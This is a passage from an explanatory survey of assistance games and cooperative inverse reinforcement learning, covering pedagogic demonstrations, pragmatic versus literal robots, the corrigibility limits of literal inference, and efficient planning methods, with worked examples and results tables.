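51 > 92θ, which means θ < 51/92 ≈ 0.554

So the human's best response is to make one of each for every θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas the expert does so only at exactly 0.5. If π^E is the expert's policy and br means "best response to", then br(br(π^E)) ≠ π^E. IRL is the right choice for the robot if the human follows π^E, but the human then does better by following a different policy.

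If the robot then learns how the human actually behaves, it has no reason to change its policy. When the human makes two staples, the robot now infers that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, so it still makes 90 staples. When the human makes one of each, the mean of θ is still 0.5. Each player's policy is now a best response to the other's, so the pair is an equilibrium. A robot that still assumed the human was an expert would wrongly conclude from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5, but it would still make the right batch.

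The example proves that expert demonstrations can be suboptimal, but the average gain from teaching is small. Only about 11% of the possible values of θ fall in the interval, and a human with θ = 0.2, which is outside it, should behave exactly as the expert does. Averaged over all possible values, teaching raises the total from 69 to about 69.3.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if these earn less reward. Something similar already happens with recommendation systems. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that some people avoid clicking on things because they don't want the system to show them more of the same.

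### Demonstrations that show more

In the office-supply game, we can find the human's best response by checking three options. For a robot that moves around a map, there are far too many possible demonstrations to check, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate the best response for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

Two behaviours with the same feature totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. A robot that uses IRL with such rewards will therefore try to match the feature totals it saw in the demonstration. The human can take advantage of this by choosing the trajectory ξ with the highest value of

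θ · Φ(ξ) − η ‖Φ_θ − Φ(ξ)‖²

The first term is the reward the demonstration earns. Φ_θ is the set of feature totals the robot would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ, so the second term penalizes the demonstration for differing from those totals. η sets how much reward the human will give up to help the robot understand θ.

The researchers tested this on a simulated grid with several overlapping areas of high or low reward. In the first half of each game, a simulated human started in the middle of the map and steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random place and steered itself. In their example, the expert goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, so the robot learns little besides where that square is. The instructive demonstrator visits both areas of high reward, so the robot's estimate of rewards across the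 whole map is much closer to the truth.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell's 2021 doctoral dissertation, gives the averages from a comparison of the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly chosen rewards, with either three or ten features. Regret is the reward the robot lost because it didn't know θ.

| | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
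|---|---|---|
| Regret, 3 features | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Regret, 10 features | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Distance from the true reward, 3 features | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the true reward, 10 features | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better on every measure (p < 0.0001), and by a much larger margin than in the office-supply game. With ten features, regret fell by nearly three quarters even though the robot's estimate of the reward was hardly more accurate. Presumably most of the remaining errors were about places that didn't affect where the robot should go.

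These figures probably overstate the benefit of teaching somewhat. The simulated human knew which algorithm the robot was using, while real people would have to guess how the robot learns and might guess wrong. The researchers had also tuned η beforehand. Finally, regret covers only the robot's half of the game, so it leaves out whatever the human gave up while demonstrating.

Instructive demonstrations led to the lowest regret, as mentioned earlier, when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. The simulated human was actually choosing with care, but a robot that allows for some mistakes gives the human more ways to tell it something. (How people really teach, and how a robot should model a noisy teacher, are separate questions.)

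### Agreeing on a pair

An optimal policy pair is the best that the two players can do, provided they can coordinate before the human learns θ. In the reduction, the coordinator gives both of them their instructions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in reality because nobody can program the human, but they suggest that the optimal pair might help in training people to be better teachers. They leave open how two independent players could arrive at policies that are best responses to each other.

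Even if they do, the result may be poor. Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example. A person demonstrates a route through a place that has no lava, where two routes are equally good. The robot must later choose by itself between a place with lava and one without. Half of all people like lava and half dislike it just as much, but they agree about everything else.

Suppose lava is worth 10 to people who like it and −10 to everyone else, and the place without lava is worth 0.

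| How the two play | Average worth |
|---|---|
| The human picks a route at random, and the robot ignores it and guesses | 0 |
| Both take the left route to mean "I like lava" | 5 |
| The human means "I like lava" by the left route, but the robot takes it to mean the opposite | −5 |

The first row is an equilibrium because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The robot ignores the route, so the human can't use it to send a message, and the human chooses at random, so the robot can't learn anything from the choice. They would both do better with a code. But the reverse code, in which the *right* route means "I like lava", would work just as well, so neither player can work out by reasoning alone which code the other will use. If they choose different codes, they do worse than if they had never tried to communicate.

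Hadfield-Menell discussed this trade-off on AXRP. In principle, a person could use left and right turns in a maze as a binary code and spell out their whole reward function. Such a code can carry almost unlimited information, but a robot that decodes it wrongly may behave arbitrarily badly. IRL carries less information but is much more robust, because it assumes only that people do roughly what they want and allows for mistakes. In the office-supply game, a designer might well accept an average loss of 0.3 out of 69 in exchange for a robot that needs no prior agreement. The navigation results suggest that the loss can be much larger.

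In an interview, Hadfield-Menell urged care in thinking about equilibria in these games. He sees their main use as showing the limits of communication. If the robot would still be unsure about something important under the best possible pair of strategies, the designer knows that the robot needs more interaction with the human before deployment.

People sometimes coordinate without an agreement because one option stands out. Two people who have to meet but haven't fixed a time might both choose noon. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* suggests that the lone expert's behavior can be the option that stands out in an assistance game, because both players can work out what someone would do with no robot around.

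In its example, two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot will each add one more. The human wants either a low shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building the low shape alone would always place the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could add the two blocks in either order, so they would start at the side half the time.

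Suppose the robot's belief in the low shape is 0.2, and the human, who does want the low shape, places a block at the side. A robot using IRL raises its belief to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The human has no better move, since placing a block on top would spoil the low shape immediately. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the calculation already assumes a perfectly rational one. If the robot initially assigns the low shape a probability of b, that probability can rise only to 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third.

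Now suppose the human expects a robot that uses IRL but occasionally makes mistakes. Someone who wants the tall shape should place their block on top, because if they place it at the side, the robot might add another one there. Someone who wants the low shape should still place theirs at the side. The two goals now lead to different actions, so a robot that responds to this human can be certain of the goal after one move. The paper proves that when every goal leads to a different action, and choosing these actions doesn't worsen performance on the task, one round of best responses starting from IRL reaches an optimal pair.

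This doesn't solve the lava problem. A lone expert who likes lava chooses between the two routes the same way as one who dislikes it, so neither route is an obvious signal of either preference. The players could still develop a code by trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that over many rounds, a human and an assistant who learn separately can come to earn at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, provided the assistant sees the reward after each round. The faster of the paper's two methods still requires the players to agree on a code before they start.

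## Humans who teach and robots that expect to be taught

Two players may need many rounds to develop a code by trial and error, but people can usually communicate without first developing one. Someone who wants to be understood chooses an action that is hard to misread, and an observer who knows this can infer more than the action alone would support. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a friend who tells you they ate some of the pizza in the fridge. You infer that some is left, because a friend who had finished it would have said so.

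A *pedagogic human* chooses actions partly to teach the robot. A *pragmatic robot* expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. A *literal robot*, like ordinary IRL, assumes that the human acts only to do the task.

People do teach when they have a reason to. In the second experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues recruited 60 people to move a counter across a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were harmless, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be harmless or take away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Half of the people just played. The other half knew that someone would watch their moves and then play on a new grid, and that the watcher's points would count towards their bonus.

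The teachers made detours over several harmless colours and stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, and still earned about as many points. A standard IRL algorithm, which made no allowance for teaching, recovered the rewards more accurately from the teachers' demonstrations than from the other group's. So a robot benefits from teaching even when it doesn't expect to be taught, but it is an open question whether expecting it would help further.

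### A loop between the human's choice and the robot's reading

In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) worked out how a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot would play an assistance game. The coordinator method requires a perfectly rational human who has agreed on a plan with the robot in advance. Fisac and colleagues instead start with a model from research on teaching, in which the teacher tends to choose whatever will lead the learner to the right belief, but makes some errors, and the learner interprets the teacher's choices accordingly. Their one change is that the human teaches only as far as it helps with the task, as in any assistance game.

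The human sees the robot's move before choosing their own, since people can often tell what a robot is about to do from how it starts. The model has four parts:

1. The human picks action a^H with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; θ)), where b is the robot's belief.
2. The robot multiplies its belief in each θ by that probability and rescales, which gives a new belief b′.
3. The robot picks the action with the highest expected Q under its belief.
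4. Q is the reward for this round plus the discounted Q that the players can expect in the next round, when the robot's belief will be b′.

The first two parts look like the Boltzmann rule and Bayes' rule from ordinary IRL, but Q now depends on the robot's belief, which creates a loop. The human's probabilities depend on Q, which depends on what the robot will believe next, which depends on the human's probabilities. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the game to look for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretation of them agree.

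The test setting, ChefWorld, is a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. Both players can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée and toast.

Suppose the bread is toasted, the tomatoes are chopped, and the human and the robot have one move left each, with the human going first. The human can either chop the spinach, which completes the salad, or wait. If the human waits, the robot can purée the tomatoes for soup or chop the spinach for salad. The dish the human wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The robot assigns a probability of 0.25 to the human wanting soup, and the human waits.

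A literal robot assumes that the human acts as though the robot already knew which dish they wanted. Someone who wanted salad would then have no reason to chop the spinach rather than wait, because the robot would chop it anyway. A pragmatic robot assumes that the human knows the robot is unsure. If the robot will make soup when the human waits, someone who wants salad has good reason to chop the spinach themselves.

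| Robot | β | Chance of waiting if the human wants soup | Chance of waiting if they want salad | Belief in soup after the wait | Robot makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Salad |
| Pragmatic | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 | Soup |
| Pragmatic | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.48 | Salad |

At β = 5 the pragmatic reading is a fixed point, because the human expects the robot to make soup after a wait, and it does. At β = 1 the same reading is inconsistent. The human's probabilities are calculated on the assumption that the robot will make soup, but a belief of 0.48 leads the robot to make salad. The robot therefore can't treat a wait from a human this erratic as a request for soup.

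The players' expectations can also confirm each other without helping the robot learn. Suppose both players expect the robot to make salad after a wait. Someone who wants salad gets it whatever they do, and someone who wants soup can't get it at all, so either one waits half the time. Seeing a wait therefore leaves the robot's belief at 0.25, and it makes salad, as expected.

### Simulated cooks

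Fisac and colleagues solved a version of ChefWorld with four recipes, which the robot initially considered equally likely. They compared a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot with the standard IRL pair, in which the human ignores the robot's inferences and the robot interprets the human's actions literally.

| How often the pair cooked the right dish | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
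|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL pair | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

At β = 5, the pragmatic-pedagogic pair succeeded more than twice as often. At β = 1, this pairing hardly helped, probably because, as in the small example, people's actions are mostly noise and therefore unreliable as signals.

These results all come from simulations. The two rows differ in both the human and the robot, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gain comes from a human who teaches and how much from a robot that expects to be taught.

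Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their much faster way to solve assistance games let them study larger kitchens. In their running example, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and tomato soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. In each round, each player prepares one portion of one ingredient or nothing. The robot starts with meat.

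A lone expert who wants soup could start with any of the three ingredients, and one who wants a sandwich could start with meat or bread. If the human makes bread, a literal robot with no initial leaning raises its belief in the sandwich only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the optimal solution, a human who wants soup makes tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here it clearly signals a sandwich, because a human who wanted soup would have made tomatoes. If each player has two turns, both can still add bread in the second.

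Waiting therefore signals that the human wants a sandwich in this kitchen and soup in ChefWorld. To interpret the waiting, the robot has to consider what the human would have done if they had wanted the other dish. You use the same reasoning in the pizza example.

With three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always cooked the right dish, while the IRL pair failed up to half the time. Malik and colleagues then paired different humans with different robots, using three ingredients and four recipes. Each robot expected either a perfectly rational human or a noisy one.

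| Human | Pragmatic robot, expects a rational human | Pragmatic robot, expects a noisy human | Literal robot, expects a rational human | Literal robot, expects a noisy human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaches, rational | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Teaches, noisy | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Doesn't teach, rational | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Doesn't teach, noisy | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

In this kitchen, the human's behaviour mattered far more than the robot's model of it. Averaged over the four robots, humans who taught succeeded more than 90% of the time. Humans who didn't teach succeeded about 70% of the time if they were rational and 40% if they were noisy. A literal robot that expected a rational human did as well with a teacher as the pragmatic robots did, so most of the benefit came from the teaching.

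Malik and his co-authors also ran a small pilot study, in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one pragmatic and one literal. Each player had two turns, so nobody could finish a dish alone. The pragmatic robot did better overall, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08). It did clearly better with five possible recipes and no better with two, three or four. Ten participants preferred it, but the researchers had told them which robot was a "student" that expected teaching, and this may have influenced their opinions. Many said they had behaved the same way with both robots, including one who described "picking her ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible".

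### Blue buttons and red buttons

A fixed point guarantees only that the players' expectations match, so opposite conventions can both be stable, as with the two routes in the lava example. Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a human who can press a blue or a red button and a robot that can pick up a blue or a red object. The blue button can mean the blue object or the red one, as long as both players follow the same convention.

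Most people would find blue-for-blue more natural, but nothing in the four equations favours it. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to consider which conventions stand out to people. When players learn a convention over many rounds, as in Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' method, it helps if the human rarely changes strategy, so that the assistant has something steady to learn from, and if the assistant adapts quickly.

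The equilibrium also requires the human to know roughly what the robot believes. Fisac and colleagues assume that people can infer this from the robot's behaviour, and treat their errors as noise. This seems optimistic. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* that people who teach robots typically can't see what the robot has learned so far. They had the robot show which action it thought should come next, in one study by directing its gaze. They found that this feedback can improve both people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot can do.

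### Which mistake is worse?

A designer usually doesn't know whether a particular person will teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer, and answer that robots should probably be literal. (They call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic".)

In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a person take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Starting from even odds, a literal robot becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden, and a pragmatic robot becomes certain. The literal robot should be more certain if the person was teaching. But if the person was just walking to work, the pragmatic robot is far too certain and may avoid the grass from then on.

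Milli and Dragan prove that, across the whole game, the pragmatic robot's mistake is never the less costly one. Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and a robot R share. H₀ is the literal human, and the literal robot R₀ is the best response to H₀. The pedagogic human H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and the pragmatic robot R₁ is the best response to H₁. Then:

- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
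- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ improves on H₀ when the robot is R₀.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching. The proof works for any game with a shared payoff, whether the payoff is reward or the accuracy of the robot's inference. The human doesn't have to be perfectly rational, as long as their teaching doesn't make things worse.

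The proof doesn't settle which robot to build, though. The literal robot's two results both lie between the pragmatic robot's best and worst results, which makes it the less risky choice but not always the better one. If a fraction p of people teach, the pragmatic robot is better on average when

p · [U(H₁, R₁) − U(H₁, R₀)] > (1 − p) · [U(H₀, R₀) − U(H₀, R₁)]

The left side is what the robot gains by expecting to be taught when the person is teaching, and the right side is what it loses when the person isn't. The gain, the loss and p all vary from task to task.

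### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan therefore tested a literal and a pragmatic robot on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. For each demonstration, both robots guessed which of the eight reward functions the person had in mind. The robots' models of people used settings from an earlier analysis of the same demonstrations.

As the proof predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just playing than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The proof also predicts that the pragmatic robot should do better than the literal one when people teach. But the literal robot did slightly better even with people the experimenters had asked to teach, although this difference was not significant. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better,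 so the problem was that real teachers don't behave like the model.

One reason could be that some of them weren't really teaching. The teaching model described 70% of the people in the teaching group better than the literal model did, while the literal model described 89.7% of the other group better. In a simulation where only 70% of the teachers taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so this can't be the whole explanation. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways not yet identified, and that these affect the literal robot less.

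Human observers fared differently when Ho and colleagues showed them the same demonstrations in the 2020 paper. These new participants judged which colours were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to communicate and told the others nothing. Demonstrations from teachers raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5. Expecting communication raised them by a factor of 1.14 (p < 0.05), with no sign that it helped less when the demonstrator hadn't been teaching. So a pragmatic reading can help, at least a little, if the observer has a good enough sense of how people teach, and the robot's model may not be good enough yet.

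### Why a better model of people can mislead a robot

Milli and Dragan tried giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of its teachers, in which people mix literal and pedagogic actions. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than a purely literal or purely pedagogic one, but a robot that used it was no better at guessing the rewards.

They explain how this can happen using an example with nine observations. In a kitchen version of the example, someone wants coffee on three mornings and tea on six.

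| | Reaches for the grinder | Reaches for a cup | Reaches for the kettle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three coffee mornings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Six tea mornings | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, if they want coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, if they want tea | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, if they want coffee | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, if they want tea | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly. It gives the nine actions a probability of (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, which is four times the (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵ that model B gives them.

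Now suppose the robot has to infer the drink from the action, starting from even odds. With either model, the grinder proves that it is coffee and the kettle proves that it is tea. Only the three reaches for a cup are ambiguous. Model A leaves the odds even each time, so the probability it gives to the three correct answers is (1/2)³ = 1/8. Under model B, a reach for a cup means tea with probability 2/3. One of these mornings was a coffee morning and two were tea mornings, so the probability of the correct answers is 1/3 × (2/3)² = 4/27, or about 0.148, compared with 0.125 for model A. Model B predicts worse and infers better. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3 instead of 2. That would give 8/81, which is less than 1/8 and would reverse the result.)

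Model B does better here because its bias towards tea happens to offset an error in the robot's starting odds, which are even although two thirds of the mornings are tea mornings. With the right starting odds, model A would have scored 4/27, or about 0.148, and model B only 16/125, or 0.128. This can't explain what went wrong in the grid experiment, where each participant demonstrated all eight rewards and even odds were correct. Even so, a model can get better at predicting behaviour without getting better at inferring goals. Its predictive score depends on every detail of behaviour, including details that are the same whatever the person wants, while inference depends only on how the probabilities differ from one goal to another.

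A robot can also infer how each person communicates while it learns what they want. The evidence for this is better in other settings. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a speaker who advises a listener on picking mushrooms. Some speakers think only of the mushrooms in front of them, while others want to give advice that will be useful later. When a pragmatic listener wrongly assumed the speaker was thinking ahead, it read too much into the advice and did worse than a literal listener. A listener that inferred the speaker's time horizon along with the rewards drew more cautious conclusions and avoided this risk. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment in which a pragmatic listener could recover real people's reward functions from what they said. *Enabling Robots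 to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports that a robot learned θ more accurately when it also kept a belief about the person's teaching strategy.

These results are consistent with Milli and Dragan's. A robot can infer a person's style only if its designer has listed that style, and Milli and Dragan's participants seem to have departed from the model in ways that weren't listed.

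### The literal robot's belief ceiling

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, by Elle Lazarski and Jaime Fisac (who also led the ChefWorld work), replies to this objection by arguing that the literal robot has a serious failure of its own. In the paper's block-building task, a literal robot that favored the tall shape built it even when the human wanted the low one.

The failure comes from counting good moves. Suppose a perfectly rational expert, working alone, has k equally good first moves for the person's true goal and m for another goal, and the person makes a move that is good for both. The expert would have made it with probability 1/k for the true goal and 1/m for the other. If the robot's belief in the true goal was b, it becomes

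(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b))

In the block task, the low shape has one good first move (at the side) and the tall shape has two (at the side or on top), so k = 1 and m = 2. The robot's belief in the low shape can therefore rise no higher than 2b / (1 + b). With a prior of b = 0.25, it reaches only 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4, so the robot still builds the tall shape.

A noisier human would leave the belief lower still. If k and m are equal, the move doesn't change the belief at all. The ceiling appears whenever every good move for one goal is also good for another, which must be common. (The coffee drinker and the tea drinker both need a cup.)

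Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot incorrigible, meaning that nothing the human can do will correct it. Unlike with an ordinary wrong guess, a person who wants the low shape can't get it by being more careful or learning how the robot works.

### One round of reasoning

Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, starts from the literal robot and goes round the loop once:

1. For each goal, work out what a lone expert would do.
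2. For each action the human could take, work out what a literal robot would believe and how it would respond, assuming that it occasionally makes mistakes.
3. For each goal, find the human action that is worth most, given those responses.
4. If the same action is best for two goals, stop and report failure.
5. Check that each chosen action still allows the best possible result for its goal. If not, report failure.
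6. Otherwise, treat each action as a signal for its goal, and have the robot do what is best for that goal.

In the block task, each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose the prior for the low shape is 0.25 and the imagined literal robot responds with β = 1. If the human places a block at the side, the robot's belief in the low shape is 0.4. Another side block then has an expected value of 0.8 and a top block 1.2, so the robot chooses the side with probability 0.40. If the human places a block on top, the robot's belief in the tall shape is 1, and it chooses the side with probability 0.88.

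| Human's block | Chance that the robot adds one at the side | Worth if the human wants the low shape | Worth if they want the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the side | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| On top | 0.88 | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Each shape now has its own best first block, so a pragmatic robot that sees a side block can be certain of the low shape, as long as the human follows this rule.

The occasional mistakes in step 2 are essential. With this prior, a literal robot that never made mistakes would always build the tall shape, so someone who wants that shape would have no reason to choose one block over the other.

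Step 5 checks whether the human can signal the goal without losing reward, which Lazarski and Fisac call zero-cost pedagogy. Someone who signals "tall" with a top block or "low" with a side block can still get the full 2 points. One round of reasoning is enough in such games because the players do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The computation takes little more time than planning for a known goal. Many tasks don't meet this condition. In the office-supply game, for example, a human with θ = 0.49 had to give up 0.02 immediately to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fisac leave for future work the games in which an action is the best signal for more than one goal.

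The certainty also depends on a perfectly rational human. In the table, someone who wants the tall shape gains only 0.56 by choosing the top block. A noisy human, with β = 1, often doesn't choose it, so after seeing a side block the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape is only about 0.40, and it builds the tall shape, just as a literal robot would. At β = 5 the belief reaches 0.86. ChefWorld showed the same pattern, with expecting to be taught helping little at β = 1 and a great deal at β = 5.

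### How much of the objection the reply meets

The reply doesn't overturn Milli and Dragan's ranking, which also holds in the block task. With a prior of 0.25 and perfectly rational humans, the pairs build the right shape this often:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human who teaches | 75% | 100% |
| Human who doesn't teach | 75% | 62.5% |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape, which people want 75% of the time, so it is right 75% of the time. Its accuracy is steady because it doesn't respond to the person at all. The pragmatic robot does worse with people who don't teach, because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side, and the robot takes this to mean "low".

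On these figures, the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach. If 70% did, as in the tile experiment, it would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 75% for the literal robot. So the reply succeeds here, and robustness isn't a sufficient reason to prefer a literal robot in every task. Lazarski and Fisac's main argument is also more about control than accuracy. Whether or not its model of people is right, the pragmatic robot responds to what they do, so someone who learns that a side block means "low" can get either shape from it, whereas nobody can get the low shape from the literal robot.

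The reply doesn't address the empirical half of the objection. Milli and Dragan found that real people who were trying to teach didn't match the model closely enough for the pragmatic robot to benefit. Lazarski and Fisac tested their algorithm on two shapes, without human subjects. Their code requires a person to imagine how an error-prone literal robot would respond to each block and act on the difference. We don't yet know how many people would do that on their first try, or learn to after a few.

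The tile experiment can't settle this either, because the demonstrators never saw a robot respond and so couldn't adjust. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach, and think simpler robots might be better for this reason. That may well work for tasks like theirs, where a literal robot learns from a good demonstration. But in the block task, a person could understand the literal robot perfectly and still have no way to tell it they want the low shape.

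## Computing and learning good joint behaviour

The block task has two shapes and two sensible first moves, so a short table is enough to work out what both players should do. Most tasks are far too large for this. In the coordinator's POMDP, each action includes a rule that names a human action for every possible θ, so the number of actions is

|A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R|

where |A_H| and |A_R| are the numbers of actions open to the human and the robot, and |Θ| is the number of possible reward parameters. In a kitchen with two ingredients, each player can prepare one, prepare the other or do nothing. With six recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ × 3 = 2,187 actions, although the robot has only three.

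Planning time grows much faster than the number of actions. A plan consists of an action now and a follow-up plan for each thing the agent might see next. The coordinator will see one of three human actions, so a two-round plan contains four choices, one for the first round and one for the second round after each possible human action. With two recipes there are 27 actions and 27⁴ = 531,441 two-round plans. With six recipes there are about 23 trillion. A planner can discard the plans that are never best, but only after generating them.

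### Working out the human's choice inside the planner

Malik and colleagues showed that the planner doesn't need to search through rules for the human. Exact planners work backwards from the end of the game, so when they consider what the robot should do in one round, they already know the value of every follow-up plan. The human knows θ and sees everything the robot sees. Once the robot's plan is fixed, we can simply calculate what each human action is worth:

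Q_H(s, a^H) = Σ T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) · V(s′; the robot's follow-up to a^H)

Here s includes θ, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A Bellman update is the step that computes a plan's value from the values of its follow-ups. The modified update fills in the human's best action as it goes:

V(s) = R(s) + γ · max over a^H of Q_H(s, a^H)

Take the sandwich (one meat, two bread) and the soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes) again, with two turns for each player. Suppose the robot plans to prepare meat first and then respond to the human's first move like this:

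| Human's first move | Robot's second move | Worth if the human wants a sandwich | Worth if they want soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | Bread | 1 | 0 |
| Tomatoes | Tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | Nothing | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wants a sandwich should do nothing or make bread, and someone who wants soup should make tomatoes. The planner finds these actions by taking the largest number in each of the last two columns, without trying all 4² = 16 rules for the human. If the robot planned to follow bread with tomatoes instead, the second row would become 0 and 1, and the person could get a sandwich only by doing nothing. The human's behaviour changes with the robot's plan, so the designer can't write it into the environment beforehand.

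Malik and colleagues prove that the modified update still finds an optimal policy for the robot. It cuts the time and memory for each planning step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. With two ingredients and six recipes this factor is 729, and only the robot's own three actions remain. They timed both versions with two ingredients:

| Recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
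| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Extra ingredients slow both versions down more than extra recipes do. With three ingredients, the standard version hadn't finished after two hours, while the modified one took five seconds.

The modified update also allows for people who make mistakes, which the coordinator reduction doesn't. The planner replaces the maximum with an average over what the person might do:

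V(s) = R(s) + γ · Σ π_H(a^H | Q_H) · Q_H(s, a^H)

Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 3, and assuming no mistakes in the second round, the plan in the table is worth 0.95 to someone who wants a sandwich and 0.87 to someone who wants soup. The value for soup is lower because only one of the four first moves leads to it. The formula works with any rule that turns action values into choices, but the designer has to know the rule. The rule can also depend only on those values, which excludes a person who makes bread out of habit.

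In larger kitchens even this is too slow to solve exactly, so Malik and colleagues added the same idea to a planner that samples possible futures. With four ingredients and four recipes, the modified planner averaged 0.63 out of 1 from 30,000 samples, compared with 0.43 for the original, though both figures varied a good deal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* judges that planning over beliefs is still intractable while a robot is working, so it looks for games that one round of reasoning can solve.

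### When the human can't see the robot's belief

Malik and colleagues assume the human knows how the robot will respond to each move, which in practice means knowing what the robot believes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. Their simulated human estimates the robot's belief using a technique called particle filtering. The human keeps 100 guesses about the belief and, after each robot action, gives more weight to the guesses under which that action was likely. The human then draws a new set of 100 guesses in proportion to the weights and teaches according to the resulting estimate.

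In ChefWorld with up to ten recipes and six ingredients, this method earned more reward than Malik and colleagues' method, whether theirs assumed a rational human or allowed for mistakes. But it needs a reasonably reliable human. The human's estimate of the robot's belief never settled at β = 0.5, but it settled after about 260 steps at β = 1 and about 80 at β = 10. The robot ended up less sure of the true recipe at β = 10 than at β = 5, which the researchers attribute to highly rational people being worse at teaching. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier ChefWorld results, where more rational humans taught better, and each figure is an average of only ten runs. The humans were all simulated, so we also don't know whether real people track a robot's belief in a similar way.

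### A task with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

All the planners described so far keep a probability for every possible θ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a task with too many possible θ to list. In their Minecraft Building Assistance Game, a person builds a house out of blocks with help from an assistant that hasn't seen the design. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each of which can be empty or hold one of nine kinds of block. Both players can move, place a block or break one, which gives each of them more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. θ is the finished house, and there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies.

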